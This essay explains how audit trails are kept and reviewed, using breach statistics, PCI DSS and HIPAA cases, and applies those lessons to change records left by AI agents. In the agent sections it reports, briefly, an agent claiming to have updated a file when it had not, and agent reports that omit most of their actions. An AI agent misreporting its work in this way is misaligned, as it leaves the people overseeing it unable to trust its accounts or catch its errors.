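# Getting audit trails read: the record of log review and its lessons for AI agent change records

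## What audit trails, log review and agent change records are

An audit trail, or audit log, is a time-ordered record of the actions taken in a computer system and who or what took them, kept for later review. In log review, a person or a program compares the recorded events with what should have happened and follows up any discrepancies. Keeping and reviewing audit trails are decades-old practices in computer security. They now also apply to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task by calling tools (database commands, file edits, emails) and that leave a record of what they did.

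Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent works overnight, removing duplicates, correcting the spelling of towns and filling in missing dialling codes, and logs 300 changes. In one of them, it mistakenly merges a father and son who have the same name and work at the same firm into one customer.

Companies can already give agents jobs like this. HubSpot, which sells customer databases, offers a command-line tool that agents can use to create, update, merge and delete records, and recommends it for scheduled and bulk work that runs without a human in the loop. According to HubSpot's help page *Merge records*, a merge can't be undone. If an agent merges the son's record into his father's, the father's record takes over the son's calls and notes, and the son's email address becomes a secondary address on it. The son's record also drops out of any fixed contact lists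 it was on. The company can make a new record from the son's email address, but somebody has to notice the problem first. If they notice the next morning, they have some tedious retyping to do. If they notice a month later, the son may have missed a renewal notice, and a salesperson may have discussed his account with his father.

### What a log entry holds

For each event, an audit trail should give the actor, the action, the object, the time and the outcome. This list has changed little since the 1980s. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) set out the minimum for government systems: the date and time, the user's identifier, the type of event, whether it succeeded, and the name of the object. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the intent of PCI DSS requirement 10?* (2014) gives a shorter version for companies that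 handle payment cards: "who did what, where, when, and how". The entry for the bad merge might read: agent's account, merge, contact 4417 into contact 2093, 02:14, completed.

NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards institute, recommends logging a command's parameters as well as its name, because knowing that a user tried to delete a log file is much more useful than knowing only that the user issued a delete command, possibly for a personal file. For sensitive applications, it also recommends logging each record's contents before and after a change. Some commercial databases now do this. Microsoft's *Retrieve the history of audited data changes* describes the audit table in Dataverse, the company's business database, where an administrator can look up who changed a record, when, by what operation, and what the old and new values were. Dataverse logs merges of records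 as a separate event type.

The actor is harder to identify when an agent makes the change, because the agent may be using an employee's account or a shared key. When Anthropic's assistant Claude changes a customer record through HubSpot's connector, the audit log attributes the change to both the user and the connector, as HubSpot's *Take Action With Claude* explains. But HubSpot's command-line tool generates no per-user audit trail in administrator mode, which most deletions require. Microsoft has introduced separate audit events for changes by AI agents, so that administrators can tell them from human ones (*Dataverse Auditing*, 2025).

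### What the record is for

The first use of an audit trail is to reconstruct what happened. When the son complains, an administrator can work back through the log to find out when and how the two customers' records were merged. NIST compares a trail kept for this purpose to an insurance policy, because nobody uses it until something has gone wrong. The log can serve this purpose however long it has gone unread, provided it still exists.

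Deterrence is a second use. People are less likely to get round a security policy if they know that the system records what they do. For this to work, according to the National Computer Security Center, a would-be offender has to know that the trail exists and that somebody actively uses it to catch offenders. Deterrence therefore depends on people believing that someone reads the trail, and they can presumably go on believing it for quite a while after the reading stops. Deterrence would not have helped the father and son, since the agent was trying to do its job.

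The third use is detecting a problem in time to limit the harm, and it is the only one of the three that depends on routine reading. The PCI Security Standards Council makes a similar distinction between logs as evidence after a compromise and daily review, which can reduce the damage. Organisations can keep excellent logs and still detect nothing from them, and breach investigators often find that the evidence had sat in the logs unread. NIST warned in its 1997 bulletin that even the best planned trail "is of limited value without timely review of the logged data".

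How soon a log should be reviewed depends on the harm the review is meant to prevent. The bulletin lists review after a known problem, periodic review, and real-time analysis, and bases the frequency of periodic review on how important it is to catch unauthorised activity. For the merged customers, the review needs to happen before the next renewal notice or sales call. A quarterly review would find the error too late to prevent any harm.

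### From a recorded event to a correction

Making a record (logging) is a separate activity from analysing it (auditing), but the computer scientist Bishop complained in the 1980s, in *A Model of Security Monitoring*, that his field used the two terms interchangeably. He divided auditing into reduction, analysis and notification, and used an office building as an example. A guard at the door logs people by signing them in and out. At the end of the day, a clerk crosses off everyone who has both arrived and left, checks whether the people still inside have permission to be there at night, and telephones the security office if one of them does not.

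The telephone call works only if someone picks up, understands what the clerk is saying and goes upstairs. An entry in a computer log has five stages to get through: being recorded, flagged, opened, understood and acted on. The bad merge can get lost at any of them. Flagging means setting an exception flag, a mark that a rule or a model puts on a record that departs from the expected pattern, so that a person looks at it. A reviewer who reads every entry can do without flags.

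1. Recorded. Dataverse logs a data change only where an administrator has turned auditing on for the whole environment, for the table and for the column, according to Microsoft's *Manage Dataverse auditing*. With a gap in those settings the merge might leave no entry. The log then holds 299 changes and looks complete.
2. Flagged. The entry exists, but the company's only rule looks for operations that failed. This one succeeded.
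3. Opened. A better rule picks out the merge and emails an administrator, who is on leave, or who stopped opening those emails in the spring.
4. Understood. The administrator opens the entry and sees that an authorised account merged two contacts with the same name and the same employer. That was the job. Nothing on the screen suggests two people.
5. Acted on. The administrator does wonder, and asks a colleague in sales, who means to check and forgets.

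In each of these cases, the company sees a finished job, a log, a database missing one customer, and no complaints. A night without any mistake would look much the same. A manager who asks whether the company logs its agents' actions will be told "yes" every time, and can truthfully repeat that to others.

The repairs have little in common, though. A more precise flagging rule does not help if the administrator does not open the emails, and neither does a clearer log entry if nobody switched auditing on. Someone who wants the record read has to find out which step is failing, and the absence of complaints does not show that.

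### What an AI agent leaves behind

An agent change record is an account of what an agent created, altered, deleted or sent during a task. The system may have logged it or the agent may have written it. A trace is a longer, step-by-step record of the agent's run, including its tool calls, their results and its commentary. In *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, the trace runs from the user's original request to the agent's final answer and includes the choice of tools, their arguments and responses, and the changes in the environment. A trace of the overnight job would include every search for duplicates and every pair of customers that the agent compared and left alone. The change record is the part that covers the 300 changes.

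Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, is a well-documented example. Microsoft lists nine types of event that the system logs automatically. The most frequent are replies to the user, calls to the language model and calls to tools. The others are the start and end of each session, decisions about which agent handles what, handoffs between agents, commands the agent ran on the Azure command line, the progress of each incident, and the user's approval or rejection in response to approval prompts, which are requests for permission before the agent carries out an action.

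For a tool call, the log records the tool's name, the arguments, the result, the agent that made the call, and an identifier that pairs the start of the call with its end. Every event also has a timestamp and a trace identifier, so a reader can follow a single request from the user's message to the response.

That record is thorough, and an engineer can use it, but anyone else may struggle. The events are stored in a monitoring service, and the reader has to retrieve them with a query language. The default query does not fetch the agent's actions, so a reader who doesn't know to change it can look at the log without seeing what the agent did.

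According to Microsoft's *Review agent insights in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent also generates a structured account after each conversation or investigation, which is easier to read. It contains a timeline of up to eight milestones, an assessment of what went well and badly, and a few lessons for next time. The assessment cites actual commands and error codes, and a button links to the original conversation, so readers can check it. But eight milestones can't list 300 changes separately. And an agent that mistook the father and son for one person would presumably report the merge as a duplicate successfully removed, because the same process produced both the work and the account of it.

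A coding agent writes a plan and a final report, while the software around it produces a log of its tool calls (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 2026). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the reports mention only a small share of the agent's actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) relays a user's complaint that an agent had reported updating a file when it had not. Still, the person who gave the task normally sees the report first.

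Some recent proposals build the distinction into the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that actually ran and the effects. The effects field holds only the observable outcome, not the agent's interpretation of it. The record also stores any human approval with the prompt the approver saw.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a record of a decision needs enough of the original input for someone to judge the choice again. A pointer to the current state of the files is not enough, because the files will have changed before the review. In the customer database, the son's separate record is gone by morning, so a reviewer needs both records as they stood at 02:14 to judge whether the merge was right.

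### Who might read it

A reviewer is the person responsible for examining a record. With agents, this is often whoever assigned the task, more by default than by decision. That person knows what they asked for, and if they work in sales they may even know the father and son, but they gave the job to an agent to save time.

A security team reads logs for intrusion and misuse. The merge was neither, because an authorised account used an authorised command for its intended purpose. NIST notes that reviewers have to understand what normal activity looks like, but a security team has no particular reason to know what a normal pair of customers to merge looks like. The team may also have a less complete copy of the record. Dataverse sends its audit events to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, but Microsoft announced in its list of retired features that from May 2026 those copies would no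 longer include the values before and after a change, to prevent data leaks. A team that works in Purview can still see who changed something, when and in which table, but has to go back to Dataverse to find out what the change was.

Auditors in this sense review an organisation's controls, from outside the team and mostly after the fact. An auditor may therefore care less about contact 4417 than about whether anybody was checking merges at all.

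The two customers affected are the readers best placed to spot this particular error, and either would see it at a glance. But they cannot view the log. Even inside the company, users need one privilege to view the history of a single record and another to view the log for the whole environment, according to Microsoft's documentation. The National Computer Security Center did count ordinary users of a system among the users of its audit mechanism, though mainly because they had to know about it for deterrence to work.

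The last possible reader is another program. Bishop's model allowed the notification to go to a program instead of a person, and NIST thought that reading the records of a large multiuser system by hand in real time was almost never feasible. The bulletin described tools that remove routine entries, look for departures from a user's habits, or search for the known signature of an attack. A program could compare the birth dates and phone numbers behind every merge the agent made that night, while a human reviewer might tire by the two-hundredth. But it could tell the father from the son only if the company had recorded something that distinguishes them.

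## How often audit trails are read before something goes wrong

Nobody counts how often people read audit trails. The closest thing to a count comes from investigators who examine a victim's logs after a data breach and note whether the logs held evidence of it and who discovered it. A team at Verizon, the US telephone company, does this work and began publishing statistics from its cases in 2008. The statistics give some support to the belief that organisations keep logs and don't read them, but they don't directly measure how often logs are read.

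### The 2008 study

Verizon's *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 500 investigations from 2004 to 2007. Over half of the victims were in retail or in food and drink, and thieves obtained payment card data in 84% of cases. Verizon estimated that its cases included about a quarter of the breaches that became public in those years, along with many that never did.

For each case, the investigators noted how the victim found out. Some cases had more than one answer, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

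| How the breach came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A third party told the victim | 70% |
| An employee noticed something | 12% |
| A system behaved or performed oddly | 7% |
| Event monitoring or log analysis | 4% |
| The perpetrator confessed or bragged | 4% |
| Routine internal audit | 3% |
| Routine audit by an outside firm | 1% |
| Other | 3% |

Victims therefore learned of a breach from their own logs about as often as from the criminal. The 4% for logs includes alerts from monitoring software, so the share that someone found by reading entries may be smaller. In the 70% of cases that a third party discovered, that party had often spotted fraud with the stolen data and traced it back to the victim. Verizon also gives a figure of 75% for outside discovery, apparently by adding in the confessions and the outside audits.

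The investigators also judged that in 82% of cases the victim could have discovered the breach itself by more diligently monitoring and analysing the event information it already had. People tend to remember this figure, but the report words it in two ways. The chapter on discovery describes the 82% as victims who could have discovered the breach, while the recommendations describe them as victims who had evidence of the events leading up to the breach before the actual compromise. The first version is safer to quote because the second is a much stronger claim. A company that could have noticed a thief in its third week on the network may not have been able to stop the thief on the way in.

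Verizon blamed the lack of a settled routine for collecting, analysing and reporting odd log activity. It rejected the explanations that companies lacked monitoring tools, that the tools didn't work, or that attackers had become too advanced for them. It said companies had been buying the tools for years and its own testing laboratory had certified many of them. In 59% of the breaches, the victim had security policies and procedures for the system but had never put them into practice.

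In just under half of the cases, the intruders reached the data within minutes or hours of their first entry. The victims took months or years to notice in 65% of cases.

### The same measures from 2010 to 2013

In later editions, Verizon added cases from police forces and other partners. Verizon's *2010 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2010) analysed 141 breaches, 57 from its own files and 84 from the US Secret Service, which investigates payment fraud. Of the victims, 86% had evidence of the breach in their log files. (CircleID's short summary, *Data Breach Report from Verizon and US Secret Service* (2010), gives 87%, which looks like an error.) Krebs on Security (2010), the journalist Brian Krebs's blog, quotes Bryan Sartin, one of the report's authors, on those victims: "the data was all there, they just weren't looking at it".

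Verizon's next edition, the *2011 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Baker, Hutton and colleagues, 2011), covered 761 breaches from 2010, more than five times as many as the previous edition. Verizon found log evidence in only 69% of the cases it had handled itself. The share of breaches discovered through log review had fallen to 0%, although with rounding that could include up to three breaches. One victim had bought a system to collect and analyse its logs, then let the administrator go to save money. The investigators found the system full of alerts about the breach.

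Verizon's *2012 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that the share of Verizon's own cases with log evidence had risen back to 84%, while log review accounted for 1% of discoveries. For the 2013 edition, Verizon pooled data from 19 organisations and counted discoveries only in network intrusions, leaving out thefts such as card skimming at cash machines. Log review again accounted for about 1% of discoveries.

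| Edition | Breaches (year) | Evidence in the victim's logs | Found through log review | Found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 500+ (2004–2007) | 82% | 4% | 70%, or 75% with confessions and outside audits |
| 2010 | 141 (2009) | 86% | – | 61% |
| 2011 | 761 (2010) | 69% of Verizon's own cases | 0% | 86% |
| 2012 | 855 (2011) | 84% of Verizon's own cases | 1% | 92% |
| 2013 | 621 (2012) | – | 1% of network intrusions | 69% of network intrusions |

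The percentages in the evidence column don't all measure the same thing. In 2008, the investigators judged whether a diligent victim could have discovered the breach. In 2011 and 2012, they recorded whether log evidence was available for forensics, which is an easier standard to meet because an expert can use a log that would have meant nothing to the victim. The change from 82% to 69% and then to 84% therefore doesn't show that companies' logging got worse and then better.

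The last column is even weaker evidence of a trend. The mix of cases changed, which is a more likely explanation than companies becoming much worse at noticing breaches between 2009 and 2011 and then recovering within a year. In 2011, Verizon's own investigators contributed 90 of the 855 cases, and much of the rest came from police forces. Police files contain breaches that the police already know about, often because they were watching the suspects, and in that edition 59% of victims first heard of the breach from law enforcement. Verizon itself says that the role of its police partners helps explain the record 92%.

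Most of the victims in that edition were also small businesses, which rarely have anyone to read a log. Verizon therefore reported larger organisations separately. Outsiders discovered 49% of their breaches, against 92% overall. Employees noticed 16%, and log review found 8%. But 21% of the larger victims found out because the thief boasted or tried blackmail, so even organisations with security staff learned of breaches from the intruder more than twice as often as from log review.

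Log review stays at the bottom throughout, accounting for 4%, 0%, 1% and 1% of discoveries, and at most 8% for larger organisations. This is the most robust result in the series, because the share stayed below 10% even though the mix of victims, partners and crimes changed a great deal over these years.

### What the breach figures can support

Investigators who say that evidence of a breach was available knew there had been a breach when they started looking. They may also have had a rough date from a bank and a list of stolen cards, and a client was paying for the search. An administrator who reviews logs routinely has none of this and must first decide whether there is anything to look for.

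The 2012 edition has a sidebar on log analysis in which Verizon charts the size of a log file over time, and the anomaly is obvious. Another chart shows a gap in the entries for remote logins, which helped the investigators date the breach. Verizon admits that all this is obvious "with glorious 20/20 hindsight". It does not say how often a log file changes size for some harmless reason, such as a sale, a new branch or a changed setting. If that happens every week, an administrator who followed up every change would have investigated many harmless ones before reaching the one that mattered.

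But Verizon points out that this kind of check takes only a few commands on an ordinary Windows or Linux machine. Hindsight makes the evidence look easier to recognise than it was, but it doesn't explain why a company would go months without looking at all. The Krebs on Security article says Sartin's team had seen companies that were desperate to install some security patch by the end of the week and "hadn't even glanced at their log files in months".

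Other features of the 2008 study may also have pushed the 82% up. Verizon only began recording a standard set of facts for every investigation in 2007, so for older cases the team went back to the files and interviewed the investigators, who may have remembered the most glaring examples best. Verizon also sells security services, so it has an interest in persuading companies to monitor more. In 66% of the breaches, the victim did not know that the stolen data was on the system. A company that thinks a machine holds nothing valuable has little reason to review its log first, however clear the entries look later.

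People who repeat the figure also tend to overstate what it shows. Krebs on Security wrote that, according to the 2010 report, victims could have prevented 86% of the breaches by looking for unusual patterns in their logs. But evidence in a log does not mean that reading it would have prevented the breach. In well over half of the cases that Verizon investigated in 2011, the thieves had removed data within hours of getting in, so someone who reviewed the logs each morning would often have been too late to prevent the first loss. In the other 40% or so, the thieves took a day or more, and a daily reviewer might have stopped them in time. Daily review could also have shortened many of the thefts it didn't prevent, since 55% of that year's breaches went unnoticed for months or longer.

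The sample also excludes some successful log reviews, because Verizon's main figures include only confirmed thefts of data. If someone spots an intruder in a log and removes them before any data is taken, the figures don't count the case.

Studying only breached companies can greatly distort estimates of how often logs are read. Suppose intruders get into 1,000 companies in a year, and half of these companies review their logs every day. Daily review stops nine intrusions in ten before any data leaves, and without it every intrusion ends in theft. The companies that review their logs suffer 50 breaches, and the others suffer 500. An investigator who studied all 550 breaches would find that 91% of the victims did not review their logs, when the true figure for the 1,000 companies is 50%. The investigator would also get a poor impression of log review, because the other 9% are all cases where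 it failed to stop the theft.

Those numbers are invented, and real log review is surely less effective. But Verizon's main analysis does exclude many incidents. For the 2013 edition, its partners reported more than 47,000 security incidents, and only 621 were confirmed breaches with enough detail to include. Some of the others may be intrusions that somebody caught early by reading a log.

The sample also leaves out breaches that nobody has discovered, which biases it in the opposite direction. Most of the stolen data in the early editions was payment card data, and banks are unusually good at detecting its theft. If 200 customers report fraud on their cards, a bank can compare their purchase histories and look for a shop where all of them paid in the same period. This method, called common point of purchase analysis, found many of the breaches in Verizon's files without any help from the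 breached companies. No equivalent method exists for medical records, passwords or engineering drawings. For this reason, Baker and colleagues thought the true numbers for breaches of other kinds of data were far worse than reported. A company whose drawings are stolen may never appear in any statistics if it doesn't read its logs.

The data therefore leave out successful log reviews and some of the worst failures, and nobody knows which gap is bigger. An organisation whose agent merges two customers' records is closer to the company with the drawings, because no bank is comparing the organisation's records with anyone else's. It will hear about the error from the son, if he works out what happened.

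Even within the sample, the rate at which logs lead to discoveries does not measure how often people read them. The statistics record only who found each breach first. A company that reads its logs every Friday might hear about a breach from its bank on Thursday. Another might read its logs every day but fail to recognise an intruder using a supplier's login, a common way in according to the 2008 study. Both would be counted as victims whose logs did not lead to the discovery.

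The long delays rule out some of these explanations. In the 2008 study, 82% of victims had the evidence to discover the breach, and 65% took months or years to discover it. If both percentages refer to the same set of cases, then in at least 47% of them (82 + 65 − 100) the victim had the evidence and still took months or years. These delays are too long to be cases where someone read the log weekly and another party found the breach a day before the next reading. Either nobody read the log in all that time, or somebody read it and did not see or report the problem.

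The figures don't distinguish between these two possibilities, but Verizon's findings suggest that both happen. In the 2012 edition, its investigators commonly heard from employees who had noticed something strange on a system, though not necessarily in a log, and said nothing because they didn't know what to do or didn't think it was important. The investigators also checked breached companies that handle cards against the card industry's security standard. Only 11% met its requirement to track and monitor access, which suggests that many had no routine for reading logs at all.

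The series suggests that when a company suffers a breach that somebody eventually finds, its logs usually contain relevant entries, but the company very seldom learns of the breach from them. That is a good reason not to assume that logging alone will alert anyone to a problem. The series does not show that 96% or 99% of logs go unread. Verizon never measured that, and its investigators were least likely to encounter the companies that read their logs to good effect.

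Reading logs also can't help when there is no usable log evidence. Verizon found none in 31% of its own cases from 2010 and 16% of those from 2011. Intruders caused part of this. In about a third of its cases, Verizon saw signs that they had wiped, hidden or altered evidence, and it considers this a low estimate because thorough tampering leaves no signs.

### Who discovers breaches and fraud now

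The figures have improved since then, at least among clients of large investigation firms. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Victims detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases and heard about it from an outside organisation in 34%, according to a summary by the news page Fixed Intel. The remaining 14% presumably heard from the attackers, as ransomware victims do.

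The median time before detection fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 days in 2023, then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 days in the most recent figure.

Some companies have surely started to read their logs, or have bought software that does it for them. But internal detection covers everything a victim might notice, including a security alert on a laptop or something that puzzles an employee, so it is weak evidence of how much was found by reviewing records. Mandiant's clients also differ from the shops and restaurants in Verizon's early files. Part of the fall in detection time may come from a shift in crime, from thieves who quietly copy card numbers and want to stay hidden to gangs that lock up a company's files and want the company to know. Mandiant describes criminal groups that aim for immediate impact and deliberately prevent recovery. Victims notice such attacks quickly whether or not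 anyone reads the logs.

Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to a subset of attackers who stay hidden on networks for long periods, often in edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet. These devices typically lack the standard monitoring data that other computers produce, so an organisation could read every log it has and still miss the attackers.

Workplace fraud is a useful comparison because businesses have had people checking ledgers, invoices and expense claims for centuries. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about frauds they have investigated, and its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 14% and management review 13%. More than half of the tips came from employees. The typical fraud had been running for a year before it was detected.

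Internal audit and management review are the closest equivalents here to log review, since both involve deliberately reading records. Together they found 27% of the frauds, several times the share that Verizon reported for logs. The comparison is rough, and this sample, like Verizon's, includes only cases that somebody discovered and investigated. But one likely reason for the gap is that internal auditors are assigned to read records and have scheduled times to do it. Even so, tips from inside and outside the company exposed more frauds than the two methods combined.

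### A more direct test: police searches for licence plates

All of these figures come from looking back after a failure. The California State Auditor instead checked whether police reviewed the logs of their licence plate databases, regardless of whether anything had gone wrong.

In February 2020, California's State Auditor reported that four agencies, including the Los Angeles police, had failed to audit how their staff used license plate cameras. These cameras, on roads and patrol cars, photograph passing plates, and an officer can search for a plate to see where and when it was photographed. The results may show where somebody works, worships or spends the night, so an officer might be tempted to look up a former partner. California law requires agencies to keep a record of each search, including who made it, when and for what purpose. Four agencies in one state are a small sample, but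 the auditor checked whether the agencies reviewed searches, so the finding doesn't depend on how many searches were improper or whether anybody complained.

Logs like these have since turned out to contain searches that many people object to. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that an officer at a Texas sheriff's office had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion, and had typed the abortion into the log as the reason. The camera company, Flock Safety, shows each agency the searches that other agencies run on that agency's cameras, so the entry was also in the logs of police departments in states where abortion is legal. The entry became public because outsiders had requested those logs under public records laws. The sheriff said the woman's family had been worried about her safety, and people still argue about whether the search was improper.

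Earlier that week, 404 Media had reported on a log from the police in Danville, Illinois. Together with other data, it showed more than 4,000 searches that police around the country had made for federal agents or with a possible immigration purpose. Illinois restricts the use of license plate data for immigration enforcement, so the Danville police had a particular reason to care how other agencies used Danville's cameras.

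Hindsight is less of a problem here than with the breaches. The officers had written their reasons in ordinary words, so a reviewer could have searched the log for "immigration" or "abortion" in a few seconds, without forensic training or a date from a bank. But the reviewer would have had to think of searching for those words, and a department has less reason to check on officers in another state than on its own staff.

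## What rules requiring log review have achieved

Many of the companies in Verizon's early breach files were already required to read their logs every day. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, dated 15 December 2004, required businesses that handle card data to review the logs of all their system components "at least daily". It was the first version of the rules now known as PCI DSS, which the card companies impose by contract. The daily review rule existed for most of the years that Verizon's 2008 study covered, yet log review accounted for only 4% of the breach discoveries.

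PCI DSS is useful for studying the effects of a log review rule. It sets how often logs must be reviewed, outside assessors every year check many of the companies it covers, and Verizon publishes some of the results. US health privacy law and the EU's AI Act are much vaguer about who must read which records, and when.

### From daily reading to compulsory software

The 2004 rule applied equally to a server that stored card numbers and a print server on the same network. It did not mention software that might help with the review. By 2010, a note in the rule allowed companies to use tools that collect logs, extract the relevant parts and send alerts (Chuvakin, 2010, *Complete PCI DSS Log Review Procedures*). The rule still required daily log review for all components.

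Version 3, released in November 2013, split the duty in two. Companies had to review all security events every day, plus the logs of systems that handle card data, critical systems, and systems with a security function, such as firewalls. They could review other logs at an interval they chose based on their annual risk assessment. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Effective Daily Log Monitoring* (2016) explains that this was meant to let companies focus on the highest-risk systems first. Some companies took "daily" to mean every business day, so the Council had to clarify that it meant within 24 hours.

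Twelve years after the first version of the rule, the Council wrote in its guidance that many organisations still struggled to review their logs daily, including some with mature security programmes. Others had decided that active monitoring wasn't worth the cost and spent the money elsewhere. The Council also thought that companies often overlooked a third part of the rule, which required them to follow up anything odd they found in the review. For example, a database administrator logging in is routine, but if it comes just after five failed attempts on the same account, somebody should find out why.

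Version 4 took effect in March 2024 and kept the split between systems whose logs need daily review and the rest. The daily-review rule is now number 10.4.1. An unofficial copy of the standard, WithPCI's *10.4.1 The following audit logs are reviewed at least once daily*, includes guidance that daily means 365 days a year. For the remaining systems, a company must now justify its review interval with a written risk analysis. The PCI Security Standards Council's *To which devices does PCI DSS Requirement 10.4.2 apply?* lists stock-control systems, print servers and some workstations as examples of these systems.

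The larger change is requirement 10.4.1.1, which has made automated log review compulsory since 31 March 2025. WithPCI's *10.4.1.1 Automated mechanisms are used to perform audit log reviews* says this is because the amount of data makes manual review difficult "even for one or two systems". Software therefore has to read the logs first, and people look at what it picks out.

Software can flag an entry, but somebody still has to open the alert and act on it. The company in Verizon's 2011 edition that had let its log administrator go had a form of automated review, but nobody read the alerts. It would fail the rules on daily review and follow-up if the assessor noticed that.

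### What an assessor can see

According to WithPCI, the assessor tests the daily-review rule by checking that the company's policies and procedures provide for daily review of everything on the list, and by observing the process and interviewing staff. For automated review, the assessor examines the log review mechanisms and interviews staff.

Suppose an assessor visits a hotel chain in October. The security manager produces a written procedure, and an analyst works through the morning's alerts, explaining each one. This is good evidence that the chain has a review process and at least one person who can carry it out. It is weaker evidence that anyone reviewed the alerts on a Sunday in March, and it shows very little about whether the analyst would recognise an intruder using a supplier's login.

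Records of completed reviews would help an assessor check whether anyone reviewed the logs on the Sunday in March, but not whether the reviewer would have noticed the intruder. An analyst who closes 200 alerts in ten minutes can leave the same record as one who thinks about each alert. To tell them apart, the assessor would need to know of something in the logs that the analyst should have caught, and the standard's tests for log review don't require that.

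Verizon, which sells these assessments, similarly wrote in its *2018 Payment Security Report* that any assessment proves only "that on the day, you'd done enough". It reported that 40% of organisations measured their compliance only once a year, for the assessment itself, and listed daily log review among the recurring tasks that most organisations found hard to manage.

Still, checking that a review process exists has some value. Many victims in the 2008 breach study had written security policies but never put them into practice. An assessor can catch such a failure by asking to watch the log review and finding that nobody knows how to open the log system.

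### The compliance figures

Verizon combines results from its own assessors with those of several other firms. It uses interim assessments, done some months before the annual one, because they show whether an organisation has let its controls lapse between annual assessments. Nearly all the organisations had passed an assessment before. For breached companies, Verizon uses the findings of its forensic investigators, who work out whether the victim met the standard at the time of the breach.

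Verizon's 2018 report has figures for both groups, and Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) brings the first group up to 2023.

| Organisations | Period | Met all of Requirement 10 (logging and monitoring) | Met its log-review control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 2017 | 73.0% | 88.5% |
| Assessed | 2022 | 70.6% | 88.6% |
| Assessed | 2023 | 60.3% | 89.2% |
| Breached | 2017 | 11.1% | – |
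| Breached | 2010–2017 | 8.4% | – |

The 60.3% counts only organisations that passed all nine of Requirement 10's controls in 2023. About four in ten failed at least one control, but only about one in nine failed on log review. Four other controls had lower pass rates: recording the right events and protecting logs from alteration (83.1% each), and synchronising clocks and keeping logs for a year (84.6% each). Since 98.5% of organisations had satisfactory written policies for monitoring, some of them must have failed to review their logs adequately.

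The fall from 70.6% to 60.3% could easily be due to chance, because the samples were probably small. Verizon does not give the number of assessment reports, but its percentages and totals fit 35 reports in 2022 and 65 in 2023. Verizon suggests that compliance generally declined that year because the move to version 4 took up time and attention. It also warns that its sample isn't representative of all assessments.

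The log-review figure has hardly moved since 2017. Among organisations that undergo a full assessment, nearly nine in ten have a review process that satisfies an assessor, even between annual visits. This is probably the rule's clearest achievement, although the figures don't show how many of these organisations would have reviewed their logs anyway. The series can't simply be extended past 2023, the last full year of the old version, because later assessments use version 4, which requires automated review.

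The figure for breached companies has attracted more attention. Kerner (2018), in *PCI-DSS Compliance Declining, Verizon Reports*, quotes a Verizon manager as saying that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach had Requirement 10 in place at the time. The article doesn't mention that this is a long-term figure. The figure for 2017 alone was 11.1%, which may well represent a single company, since percentages such as 11.1%, 33.3% and 55.6% suggest that Verizon's data for that year covered only nine breached companies. The long-term figure is presumably based on more cases, because Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) mentions nearly 300 investigations of card breaches from 2010 to 2016.

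The fairest comparison is within a single year. In 2017, 73.0% of assessed organisations met Requirement 10, against 11.1% of breached ones. A gap like this can appear even if monitoring has no effect on breaches, so it does not show that good monitoring prevents them.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 700 are well run, so they keep proper logs and install security patches promptly. The other 300 do neither. Intruders break into 1% of the patched companies and 20% of the unpatched ones, which makes 7 breaches and 60 breaches respectively. An investigator would find proper logging at only 10% of the breached companies, compared with 70% of all companies, entirely because of the difference in patching.

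Breached companies also neglected other requirements. Over the long term, 21.8% of them met the requirement on secure systems, which includes patching, 22.0% met the one on security testing, and 38.3% met the one on malicious software. Fewer met Requirement 10 than any of these. In an appendix to Verizon's 2018 report, Baritchi, a director at the accounting firm KPMG, adds that it was the only one of the twelve requirements on which breached companies were getting worse. This is some reason to suspect that monitoring matters in its own right.

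Another possible explanation is that the two groups contain different kinds of company. Full assessments are mainly for large merchants and service providers, while smaller merchants usually assess themselves by questionnaire. A small shop that never had a full assessment can therefore appear only in the breached group.

Different people also examined them, in different ways. An assessor relies heavily on documents, interviews and observation. A forensic investigator already knows that card data has probably leaked, and part of the job is to find where the victim fell short of the standard. The investigator also needs the logs, so will certainly notice if they are missing. A few victims may even fail Requirement 10 because of the breach itself, since it covers protecting logs from alteration, and intruders sometimes wipe them.

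Log review may still be useful. As with the discovery figures, companies that catch an intruder in time are missing from the breached group, so part of the gap may be a real effect of monitoring. The figures don't show how large that part is. They also cover Requirement 10 as a whole, so they don't show how many breached companies met the log-review control. A better test would follow similar companies before and after they began daily review and measure how long intruders stayed undetected.

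### Health records and "regular" review

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and health insurers to have procedures to "regularly review records of information system activity", such as audit logs and access reports. Most have had to comply since April 2005. The rule does not define "regularly". Each organisation sets its own schedule based on its risk analysis, so a small clinic need not follow the same schedule as a large hospital group.

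The rule has no annual assessor either. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it and usually looks into an organisation's log review after a breach report or a complaint.

The best-known case is Memorial Healthcare System, a non-profit hospital group in South Florida, which agreed in February 2017 to pay $5.5 million. Employees and staff at affiliated doctors' practices had improperly seen or received the information of 115,143 people. For 80,000 of them, somebody had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated practice, which was used to open patient records every day from April 2011 to April 2012. The group had policies on who could have access, but HHS found that it had failed to review system activity regularly, although it had identified this as a risk in its own analyses several times between 2007 and 2012.

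Someone reviewing the log could still have missed the misuse, because the login was valid and the hospital group may not have known that the employee had left a practice it didn't run. To catch it, the reviewer would have had to compare active accounts with an up-to-date staff list from each practice. The misuse went on for a year, so even a quarterly comparison would have cut it short.

HHS has returned to unreviewed logs several times since:

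- In 2018, the insurer Anthem paid $16 million after a breach that affected almost 79 million people. Inadequate procedures for reviewing system activity were among the failings.
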